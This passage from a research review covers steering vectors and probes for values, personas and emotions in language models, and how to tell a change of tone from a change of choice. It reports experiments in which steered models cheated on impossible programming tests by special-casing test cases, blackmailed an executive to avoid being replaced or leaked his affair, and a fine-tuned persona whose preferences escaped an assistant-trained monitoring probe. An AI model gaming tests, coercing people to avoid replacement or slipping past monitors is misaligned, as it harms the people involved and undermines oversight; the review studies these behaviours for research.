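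Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one made the model avoid it, while adding the vector made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that the assistant already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase.

The causal evidence comes only from Gemma. The Qwen vector predicts choices well but has not yet been shown to influence them. In a pilot on Qwen with ten pairs of tasks, the probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering moved the choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering did not help. The researchers note that steering with a single direction tends to work less well in models like Qwen, which send each token through only some of their parts.

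Even in Gemma, the model's choices do not seem to depend on the vector. When the researchers removed it from the hidden state at every token, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 97% the same. The researchers' explanation is that many directions contribute to a choice and removing a random one may disturb some of them. Alternatively, the random removals may have taken away a larger part of the hidden state. Reporting the size of each removal, as Raj did for steering, would help to decide between these explanations.

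In a patching experiment, the researchers copied the hidden state at the end of the user's turn from a run with the two tasks in the opposite order. In one set of prompts, this reversed the model's choice 84% of the time. The choice still reversed 75% of the time when they renamed the options from letters to numbers, but only 31% of the time when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. This suggests that the hidden state contains both a preferred task and a preferred slot. In a benevolence study that offers two options, a probe at this token could therefore pick up "the first option" unless the researchers vary the order.

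### Testing the vector on seven characters

The researchers then compared seven characters: the default assistant, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and the evil persona. They measured each character's utilities separately and applied the probe trained on the assistant to all seven.

Most of the characters share some of the assistant's tastes, so a probe that only tracked the assistant's preferences could still correlate positively with another character's utilities. The researchers therefore used the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the character's as a baseline, which such a probe should not beat. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's utilities and +0.243 with the probe's predictions. Probes trained on the other characters also beat their baselines in all 42 combinations of training and test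 character.

The correlation of 0.243 has the right sign but accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. In another analysis, across the 30 combinations that leave out the assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the character who was speaking and 0.67 with those of the character it was trained on. So a probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker would, on average, match the mathematician's utilities better than the slacker's. The readings combine a part that follows the current character with a larger part that does not.

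Probes predict a new character's preferences better when they are trained on several characters. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation with the new character's preferences was 0.49 for probes trained on one character and 0.71 for probes trained on four. Devbunova's paired training similarly varied the format so that the probe could not rely on it.

Steering carried over between characters better than prediction did. When the researchers added the assistant's vector to one task and subtracted it from the other, the average probability of choosing a task across the six prompted characters went from 0.05 to 0.95. The probability moved by at least 0.81 for every character.

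A probe trained on the standard assistant may not work on a character created by fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, such a probe beat the baseline for all eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned, though this result uses the best layer for each character. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. The sadist's probe reached 0.71 on the sadist's own utilities, so its preferences were readable in some other direction. A value component found in an assistant may therefore be useless for monitoring the same model after training has changed its character, which is when monitoring would matter most.

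### Does the vector track preference or compliance?

In most of these experiments, the prompt determines the character's preferences. A task the character likes also suits the prompt, which is close to what Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. The vector could represent how well an option fits the prompt and still produce the reversal, the cheese results and the transfer between characters.

The researchers added the vector while the evil persona answered open questions about itself, and a judge model's rating of how evil it sounded rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The default assistant's rating stayed at 1.02, near the bottom of the scale. This result fits particularly well with the reading that the vector strengthens whatever role the prompt sets up.

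Gilg and colleagues consider this explanation and give several arguments against it, which differ in strength:

- *Steering can oppose the persona prompt.* Adding the vector to a harmless task made the evil persona choose it. A general push to obey the persona prompt would have favoured the harmful task wherever the researchers added it. However, the vector might still mark one task as the one the prompt calls for.
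- *Distance from the prompt matters little.* When the persona prompt stood in an earlier turn of the conversation, steering moved choices from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 before. This is weak evidence, because the model could still read the prompt.
- *The training data contained no persona prompt.* A probe fitted to the default assistant had no direct reason to learn compliance with one. The researchers grant that a compliance feature could still correlate with the assistant's preferences.
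- *Some characters have no prompt.* The fine-tuned Llama characters come from the model's weights, so their persona cannot be an instruction in the text. The failed transfer to the fine-tuned sadist makes this argument less secure.
- *The prompt does not always determine the choice.* The researchers told the models, for example, that they loved mathematics and hated cheese, then offered a mathematics problem about cheese. On such tasks, changes in the probe's score had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in choice.

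The last argument is the most persuasive because no single choice would count as obeying. But a component that added up how well a task suited each sentence of the prompt could produce nearly the same result. The researchers conclude only that the evidence weighs against simple compliance as an explanation. They do not claim to have ruled out every explanation based on instructions or on how prominent a task is.

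The two readings make different predictions when a model does not do what the prompt asks. Suppose a researcher tells the model to play someone who always puts dinner first, and in some runs it chooses the drive to hospital anyway. In those runs, a preference component should favour the drive, while a compliance component should favour the booking. The researcher can check which it does without steering the model.

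### Splitting value vectors by how researchers obtained them

Han and colleagues study compliance by comparing the unprompted and prompted versions of each value vector. For the prompted version, they used five templates, such as "You value Stimulation" followed by a definition, with 100 wordings of the definition for each value.

They separate the two vectors in two ways. The first uses the same projection that researchers use to remove shortcuts, subtracting from each vector the part that lies along the other and leaving a remainder of each. The second, singular value decomposition, finds the line closest to both vectors, which is their shared axis. The line at right angles to it in the same plane represents the contrast between them.

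A hypothetical model has three coordinates, one each for the value itself, varied vocabulary and compliance. The axes in the table are not scaled to length 1.

| Vector | Value | Varied vocabulary | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted vector | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted vector | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared axis | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast axis | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Remainder of the unprompted vector | 0.3 | 1 | −0.9 |
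| Remainder of the prompted vector | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1 |

The shared axis mostly represents the value, but it also contains a little of everything else. The contrast axis is a single line, and Han and colleagues call one end unique to unprompted expression and the other unique to prompted expression. The two remainders also point in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine is −0.9, which in general is the negative of the cosine between the original vectors. If one remainder makes vocabulary more varied and the other makes it narrower, these may be two descriptions of the same effect.

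### Steering with the whole vectors and the remainders

The researchers steered models with all four vectors while the models filled in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read descriptions of people who hold certain values and rate how similar they are to each person on a scale from 1 to 6. The vectors came from English text, but the researchers also gave the questionnaire in four other languages. The table shows how much the score for the target value rose in Llama-3.1-8B at moderate steering strength.

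| Vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| Prompted | 1.73 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 2.12 | 0.43 |
| Remainder of the unprompted vector | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Remainder of the prompted vector | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 0.41 |

The prompted vectors raised the scores most in four of the five languages. Averaged over the languages, their remainder kept about three quarters of the effect, while the remainder of the unprompted vectors kept about a third. So a vector can still raise questionnaire scores after losing everything it shares with the way the model expresses the value unprompted. When GPT-4o scored the models' free-form answers from 0 to 10, the unprompted remainder had almost no effect, and the prompted remainder added 0.22 to 0.47 points.

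Transfer to other languages is evidence that the vectors encode more than particular words, but it isn't evidence against tone. The same is true of the informality features of Kialy and colleagues. The transfer also fails easily. At twice the strength, both whole vectors lowered Llama's scores in Chinese and Korean. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even moderate strength lowered the score in seven of the eight combinations of vector and non-English language.

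The researchers also classified individual neurons by whether their output vectors lay closest to the shared axis or to one end of the contrast axis. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the shared neurons raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.44 points across the five languages. Neurons unique to prompted expression raised them by 0.86, and those unique to unprompted expression by 0.39. This supports the view that the shared part contributes most to the model's expression of values, but it gives little evidence of what the neurons respond to. Automated descriptions identified a value-related meaning for only 5 to 9% of the selected neurons, depending on how strictly the researchers selected them.

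GPT-4o-mini preferred the steered answers to dilemmas, but not necessarily because they gave different advice. One of the 2,973 dilemmas asks whether a manager, Emily, should make a colleague with problems at home work overtime. Without steering, the model already recommended flexible hours and a lighter workload. With the unprompted benevolence vector, it was firmer, opening with a statement that she should not ask for overtime, but much of its advice was the same. The verdicts also depend on the judge, since GPT-4o-mini and three other judge models agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

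The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which uses text-based adventure games, comes closer to measuring choices. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the power vectors raised its power-seeking score by 6.6% (unprompted) and 11.3% (prompted), while both benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3%. The effects are modest but in the expected directions, and they do not depend on a judge's opinion of which answer sounds more benevolent.

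### Varied vocabulary and obedience

Han and colleagues decoded the vectors at the model's last layer to see which words each one promotes. The prompted vectors concentrated on a few words closely tied to the value, such as "success" for achievement. Their remainders were even more concentrated on such words, and about 20% of their top words were not English, such as the Korean for "by oneself" under self-direction. The unprompted vectors spread their effect over more words, with a normalised entropy of 0.313, compared with 0.141 for the prompted ones.

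The answers also differed in Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of distinct two-word sequences in the English answers was 0.402 with the unprompted remainder and 0.203 with the prompted one. The gap was much smaller in the other two main models, at 0.395 against 0.369 in Llama and 0.402 against 0.396 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The claim that unprompted expression promotes varied language therefore depends heavily on one model.

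Some of the variety unique to unprompted expression may reflect the subject of the conversation rather than a richer representation of the value. For power, the remainder of the unprompted vector promotes "business", "industry" and "portfolio". When no prompt asks for power, whether an answer expresses it probably depends heavily on the question, and questions about business invite such answers more than questions about gardening.

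The average difference between the prompted and unprompted vectors accounts for 48 to 68% of the variation among the ten values' individual differences. The researchers added this average direction under two prompts to check whether it carried more than the phrase "you value". It raised the target value's questionnaire score under "You value ..." and lowered it under "You do *not* value ...". The direction therefore strengthens the effect of the instruction, even when the instruction is not to hold the value.

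"Instruction following" may still be too broad a name for this direction. On a benchmark of simple, checkable instructions, such as using a keyword or a given format, steering at the highest strength reduced Llama's accuracy from 30% to 15% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 21% to 10%. Only Qwen2.5-7B improved, from 28.5% to 30.4%. The researchers conclude that the direction adjusts how strongly a model uses abilities it already has. On this evidence, steering along the direction does not make models follow instructions better in general, although general damage from steering could hide an increased tendency to comply.

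### What this implies for "you value X" vectors

The prompted vectors contain compliance partly because of how the researchers computed them. Every answer in the prompted condition followed an instruction to prioritise the value, so expressing the value can't be distinguished from obeying the instruction in those answers.

Adding answers to the opposite instruction would separate them. Suppose that expressing the value contributes $a\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{value}}$ to the difference between the two sets of answers, and obeying contributes $b\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{comply}}$. When the prompt says to hold the value, answers that express it obey. When the prompt says not to hold it, answers that express it disobey:

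$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{told to}} = a\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{value}} + b\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{comply}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{told not to}} = a\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{value}} - b\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{comply}}$$

The average of the two vectors is $a\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{value}}$. Half of their difference is $b\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{comply}}$, which a researcher could use as a shortcut direction for projection. The cancellation will be imperfect in practice, because $a$ and $b$ may differ between the two prompts and because models that usually obey will produce few examples of disobedience.

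Removing the value's name from the prompt changes the promoted vocabulary much less than removing the instruction altogether. Han and colleagues kept the instruction but reworded their prompts to describe behaviour, such as seeking out difficult tasks and enjoying recognition, without the word "achievement" or words usually associated with it. The entropy of the promoted vocabulary rose only from 0.141 to 0.159, far below the 0.313 of the unprompted vectors.

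What contaminates a vector depends on which texts a researcher subtracts from which:

| Texts compared | What differs besides the value |
|---|---|
| Answers under "you value X" and answers without a prompt | The presence of an instruction, and role-play |
| Answers under "you value X" that do and do not express X | Whether the model obeyed |
| Answers under "you value X" and under "you value the opposite of X" | The vocabulary and manner of the two characters; obedience cancels out if the model obeys both equally |
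| Unprompted answers that do and do not express X | The topic of the question, and tone |

Su and colleagues identified their value neurons using a contrast like the one in the third row, but with opposed descriptions instead of direct instructions. This is another reason to suspect that those neurons reflect register and persona more than compliance.

Researchers can directly check an existing "you value benevolence" vector by steering against the prompt. They tell the model to put its own plans first, add the vector, and have the model choose between the drive to hospital and the restaurant booking. The model should choose the drive more often if the vector mainly encodes benevolence, and keep the booking more often if it mainly encodes compliance with the prompt.

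## Separating a change of tone from a change of choice

A "benevolence" vector can change what a model recommends, how it phrases the recommendation, or both. Scoring only the overall impression doesn't separate these effects, so researchers need to measure tone and choice separately, using the same intervention and prompts. If the model would normally keep the restaurant booking, there are four possible outcomes.

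| | Still keeps the booking | Switches to the drive to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Same tone** | The component does nothing here, or the intervention is too weak | The component affects the choice, and not by way of tone |
| **Warmer tone** | The component encodes a register, or the choice was too firm to move | The component could be a value, a persona or a mixture |

If intervening on a component changes the model's choice but not its tone, that is the strongest evidence that the component encodes a value. This result rules out only tone, however, because a component that favours any option mentioning a hospital would produce it too. A warmer tone with the same choice suggests that the component encodes just tone, but this is convincing only if it holds over a range of intervention strengths, because wording may shift before a decision does.

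### Measuring each one

The cleanest way to measure choice is to ask the model for a single letter, A or B, which leaves no room for tone. The researcher presents the options in both orders and compares the probabilities of the two letters. Counting the selected answers is less sensitive. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a steered model had to pick between extraverted and introverted statements, and its selections changed in steps rather than gradually. A small shift in preference could therefore go unnoticed until it was large enough to change the answer.

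When the model writes freely, the researcher has to extract its decision from the text. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a language model to find the decision in each response, such as how much money the model shares in the Dictator Game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The language model separately rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly the response expresses a trait such as altruism. If an "altruism" vector raised this rating but left the amount shared at $20, it would be a vector for sounding generous.

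Extraction also needs a rule for answers whose wording conflicts with their substance. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) classifies a reply to a harmful request as harmful assistance if it gives usable help, even if it also contains warnings or refusal phrases. The equivalent rule for benevolence would classify an answer by what it recommends, regardless of how much affection or regret it expresses.

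People or a language model can measure tone by rating the warmth of each answer without being told which answers came from the steered model. Raters may score an answer as warmer because it recommends helping, so they should compare answers that recommend the same action.

Another test is to remove the tone with a neutral rewrite. A language model restates every answer in flat prose, keeping the recommendation and the reasons, and a judge compares the rewritten versions. Suppose the judge prefers the steered answer in 80 of 100 pairs before the rewrite and in 55 after it. If the answers did not differ, the judge would pick each about 50 times, so wording accounts for about 25 of the 30 extra wins. Someone should also check that each rewrite keeps the recommended action, since a careless rewrite could remove content along with tone.

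### Persona vectors and the judge that scores them

Many steering studies use neither measure and instead rely on a judge model's rating of the whole answer. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as evil and sycophancy, are a leading example. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, both build on the method, which has five steps:

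1. Write several instructions that ask for the trait and several that ask the model to avoid it, and pair them with ordinary questions.
2. Have the model answer each question under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. In Subbiah and colleagues' version, answers written to show the trait stay in the data if they score above 50, and answers written to avoid it stay if they score below 50.
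4. Compute the difference-in-means vector from the remaining answers.
5. Add the vector while the model answers, and have a judge score the results.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues give an example of an "evil" answer to a question about a neighbour's lost wallet. It recommends keeping the cash and adds that the neighbour should have been more careful. A single score for evil can reflect either the harmful advice or the callous remark.

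The filter in step 3 can build such a bias into the vector. For example, a judge of benevolence might give 60 points for warm wording and 40 for recommending help.

| Answer | Score | Kept if the model was told to be benevolent | Kept if the model was told not to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm offer of help | 100 | Yes | No |
| Tender refusal | 60 | Yes | No |
| Curt offer of help | 40 | No | Yes |
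| Curt refusal | 0 | No | Yes |

The filter leaves only warm answers in the first group and only curt answers in the second, though both groups can contain offers and refusals. It removes curt offers from the first group and warm refusals from the second, and these answers would have kept warmth out of the vector. Subbiah and colleagues also use the judge to choose the layer and steering strength, so a bias towards tone can affect the data, the settings and the final score.

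According to Subbiah and colleagues, Chen's team found that the judge's scores correlated well with human ratings for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. This supports using the judge in place of human raters. But people rating how benevolent an answer seems may also give warm answers higher scores, so agreement between the judge and human raters doesn't show that the score measures choice.

### The method works well for pure style

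Subbiah and colleagues applied the method to 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Formal tone, informal tone, all-caps emphasis, bullet points, step-by-step structure and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest to steer in both models. None of these is a standard for choosing between actions. A high trait score after steering therefore shows that the method found something the model can express, but this may be only a surface feature such as capitalization.

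How easily a trait can be steered is a poor guide to whether it is a matter of style, because some styles are hard to steer. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten hardest preferences to steer in both models. In Bas and Novak (2025), *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, which covers 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards capital letters often did worse than prompting for them. The two studies' results may differ because Bas and Novak used a fixed layer, while Subbiah and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each preference.

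A trait score can also be high when the answer no longer contains a usable choice. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. But across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompted answers. An answer that strays from the hospital question can still sound kind, so a study of choice should report how many answers recommend one of the options.

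Many of Subbiah and colleagues' vectors also had weaker effects when the models wrote summaries and emails instead of answering the short questions used to build the vectors. The judge and its scale also differed between these tasks, so some of the drop may come from the change in scoring.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide some evidence that training can affect a model's manner and conduct differently. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example answers weakened steering towards impoliteness, but steering towards evil or sycophancy weakened only when the model was trained on preferences between answers. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still steered the finished model. The barely fluent model may already have a rough concept of evil, or it may have learned only a menacing manner that the judge scores highly. Measuring the finished model's choices would help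 distinguish these explanations.

### Empathy as three ways of replying

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* shows that a single label can cover several mechanisms. It divides empathy in replies to people seeking support into three: acknowledging the person's feelings, interpreting their situation, and exploring it with questions. A trained classifier scores each from 0 to 2. For each mechanism, the researchers computed a vector from 100 replies that show it and 100 that don't, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

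The empathy vectors point in different directions. Those for acknowledgment and exploration are almost orthogonal, while the interpretation vector has a cosine of about −0.3 with acknowledgment and −0.5 with exploration. Steering Llama towards exploration raised its exploration score by 0.57 and lowered its acknowledgment score by 0.225. A total empathy score would combine this gain and loss, and neither change shows whether the model gave the person better advice.

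The scores also depend heavily on the scorer. The researchers had the classifier and GPT-5-mini score the same replies using the same definitions. The table shows their scores for steering towards interpretation at the higher of two strengths.

| Model | Classifier: unsteered score | Classifier: change | GPT-5-mini: unsteered score | GPT-5-mini: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | +1.08 | 1.875 | +0.065 |
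| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | +0.47 | 1.775 | −0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | +1.36 | 1.75 | +0.15 |

GPT-5-mini had already scored the unsteered replies near the maximum, so its scores had little room to rise. This explains why they changed so little, but not why the two scorers disagreed so much before any steering. For the other two mechanisms, the two scorers mostly agreed on the direction of the effect.

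Exploration may be the clearest case of form being mistaken for substance. The researchers computed the vectors from the hidden state at a reply's last token, which in an exploratory reply may well be a question mark. They acknowledge that response style could confound their results and interpret exploration steering as control over the classifier's score rather than evidence of deeper exploratory reasoning.

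Persona prompts also changed the scores. Telling Llama that it was a cynical person lowered its acknowledgment score by 0.55. Across models, though, the three vectors accounted for only about 3% of the squared change that personas produced in the hidden states. Three random directions would account for less than 0.1%, so the vectors do capture something about personas, but a researcher who monitored only these vectors would miss most of what a persona changes.

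### Emotion vectors as a test of tone against decision

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) measured both actions and wording in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper studied emotions, which differ from values because an emotion such as desperation is not a standard for ranking options. Its design can still be used to study values, because emotions and values both tend to affect how a character speaks and what it decides. A desperate character sounds frantic and takes risks, just as a benevolent one sounds warm and helps.

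For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about characters who feel that emotion. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms. To get each vector, they averaged the hidden states over an emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then projected out the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. Even so, the "desperate" vector promotes the words "desperate" and "urgent".

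One test changed only the dose in a user's message. The user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain, at doses ranging from safe to dangerous. The emotion vectors' activations changed with the dose. In a second version, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the words stayed just as cheerful. The early layers showed no systematic difference.

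A detector of emotional words or tone would not respond in this way, so the vector reflects what the situation means. But a model could understand an overdose without that understanding affecting its choices. A similar test for benevolence could keep a message's cheerful wording the same and vary only how many people an action would help.

**Choosing between activities.** The researchers next gave the model pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud, and compared the probabilities of the answers A and B. From these comparisons they computed an Elo rating for each activity, as for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the probability of choosing activity *i* over *j* is

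$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the ratings. The activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's description had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's rating, and that of the "hostile" vector a correlation of −0.74.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the model as it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities started with the same rating, steering one of them would change its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" or 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the size and direction of the effect closely followed each vector's correlation with preference before steering (r = 0.85), a pattern that a general disturbance would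 not produce.

The model answered with a single letter, so a judge's preference for cheerful prose can't explain the result. But the steering may have changed how the model interpreted the activity. When the researchers asked for a description of defrauding elderly people, the unsteered model declined. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, meaning 30% of the average length of the hidden states, the model described the fraud as delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used in the Elo test, it wrote about spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misinterpreting the option. In a study of benevolence, researchers should use only strengths at which the model can still describe each option correctly.

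The vectors may also represent something more general than particular emotions. The more pleasant a language model rated an emotion, the more positively the activation of that emotion's vector correlated with preference (r = 0.76). General pleasantness could therefore explain much of the effect, as general approval could for Gilg and colleagues' preference vector. The correlations of the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors with preference were similar at all depths, but steering with these vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

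### When actions change without emotional wording

The strongest evidence comes from seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. The model can report this or cheat, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. Cheating is visible in the code, whatever the model writes about it. As the researchers increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70%. Over the same range for the "calm" vector, it fell from about 65% to 10%.

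On a task that asked for a very fast function to add up a list, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering. Steering toward "desperate" or away from "calm" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, and steering the opposite way in either case lowered it to zero. When steered away from "calm", the model wrote in capital letters, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat, but when steered toward "desperate", it explained its shortcut in ordinary technical prose with no visible emotion.

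So on this task the choice changed without an emotional tone. The agitated transcripts show that a programming task leaves room for emotional language. The measurement of tone is weak, because the researchers judged it by reading transcripts and did not report blind ratings. The unsteered model also cheated sometimes, so raters could keep the action constant by comparing the tone of cheating transcripts from the steered and unsteered models, without knowing which was which.

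In another scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed too much awareness of being tested to attempt blackmail. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. This time the model's reasoning became frantic in both cases.

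When both tone and choice change, the change in tone could be causing the change in choice. What the model writes depends on the reasoning it has already written, so panicked sentences early on might make blackmail more likely later. A researcher could test this by rewriting the steered reasoning in neutral prose and having the unsteered model continue from it. If the blackmail rate stayed high, the panicked wording would not be necessary for the effect, though the arguments in the rewritten reasoning could still be causing it.

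Panic does not fully explain the increase in blackmail, because subtracting the "nervous" emotion vector also increased it, and the model then sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so a positive or negative mood does not explain the results either.

The researchers also built "deflection" vectors from dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and shows another. Adding one of these vectors typically makes a character deny the emotion, such as by insisting he isn't desperate. In the blackmail scenario, the anger-deflection vector became active while the model wrote its polite, threatening email. But steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on the blackmail rate. They seem to affect how a speaker presents an emotion more than what the speaker does, though the evidence about tone comes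 from dialogues outside the blackmail scenario.

The same vector can change only the tone when subtracted but change the advice itself when added. In one example, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. By default, Claude politely explained this as coincidence and suggested a test with a dated painting. With the "loving" vector subtracted, it gave much the same explanation and advice more bluntly. With the vector added, it called the paintings a profound gift and encouraged the belief.

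| Intervention | Change in what the model did | Change in how it sounded |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" added, programming task | Cheated more | None visible |
| "Calm" subtracted, programming task | Cheated more | Agitated |
| "Desperate" added, blackmail scenario | Blackmailed more | Frantic |
| "Nervous" subtracted, blackmail scenario | Blackmailed more | More confident |
| "Loving" subtracted, painting conversation | Little | Blunter |
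| "Loving" added, painting conversation | Encouraged the false belief | Warmer |

In the last row, the steered answer is the warmest of the three and probably the worst for the user, but a study of benevolence could score it highest if its judge rewards tone.

The categories used to score the model's actions also matter. When the researchers subtracted "calm" at a strength of 0.1, the model often revealed the affair to the whole company instead of threatening the executive. This is not blackmail, so a measure that records only blackmail or no blackmail could show a drop in bad behaviour when the model had switched to another harmful action.

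### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusal raises the same problem, since a model can decline because it represents the request as harmful or because something has triggered its usual refusal phrases. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) finds different directions for harmfulness and refusal. Hidden states at the last token of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's closing tokens, cluster by whether the model will refuse.

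Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

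The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgment, because a direction that only triggered refusal phrases should have favoured "No". The second result is less clear, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that a refusal direction might promote. The model's judgment could have stayed the same, or the push towards "No" could have hidden a change. Using arbitrary labels for the two answers, such as "red" and "blue", would remove this ambiguity.

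In a discussion of the work, one of the researchers explained that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers, and that the direction may act shallowly, by producing refusal words. It is still unknown whether models also represent the decision to decline separately from those words. Later work also treats the two directions as separable, and *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple them more closely.

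A benevolence study could use the same design. The researcher would describe the neighbour's situation and ask the model which option helps someone more, with "red" and "blue" as the answers, and separately ask it to choose. A component that changes the first answer affects the model's judgment of who benefits. One that changes only the second answer affects how much the model weighs that judgment when choosing, or how it turns the judgment into a reply.

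## Comparing what the model says it values with what it chooses

Many value studies steer the model and then have it fill in a questionnaire, without ever making it choose between two options. Han, Lim and colleagues did this with Schwartz's portraits, and Yu and colleagues did it with statements about moral foundations. The model's answers are descriptions of itself, and a steering vector can change those descriptions without changing any decision the model makes.

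### What a questionnaire score can hide

The texts that researchers use to compute a value vector often describe the trait in much the same terms as the questionnaire they later give the model. Suppose a researcher computes a benevolence vector from answers to the prompt "You care about the people around you", then asks the steered model how much it resembles someone who likes helping those close to her. The prompt and the questionnaire item mean nearly the same thing, so a higher rating shows little more than that the vector strengthens what the prompt described. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) examines a related weakness, item transparency, in which respondents can tell what an item measures.

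Agreeing also costs nothing, so a model can rate both helping a neighbour and keeping its own plans as very important.

A vector may even raise a score just by making the model prefer high ratings. Psychologists guard against this with reverse-keyed items, on which a high rating counts against the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" a reverse one. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the two kinds to separate the trait from response bias. If *F* and *R* are the average raw ratings on forward and reverse items, and *m* is the midpoint of the scale, then

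$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose steering raises both averages from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale. The trait estimate stays at 3, while the bias rises from 0 to 1. A questionnaire with only forward items would show the trait rising by a full point.

On five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation among 56 models, compared with 9 to 16% among people. The models were unsteered, so these figures don't measure how much of a steering effect is response bias, but the bias is large enough to check for.

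### The gap between reports and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the personality scores of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behaviour in tasks such as a card game and a test of whether they give in to a user's opinion. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but had a small and inconsistent effect on how often they gave in.

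In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a similar gap for stated values. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 scenarios. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to choose between an action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. The two answers conflicted in 14 to 19% of cases. The actions were short first-person descriptions, such as making health care decisions for the whole family, so picking one is still close to answering a questionnaire.

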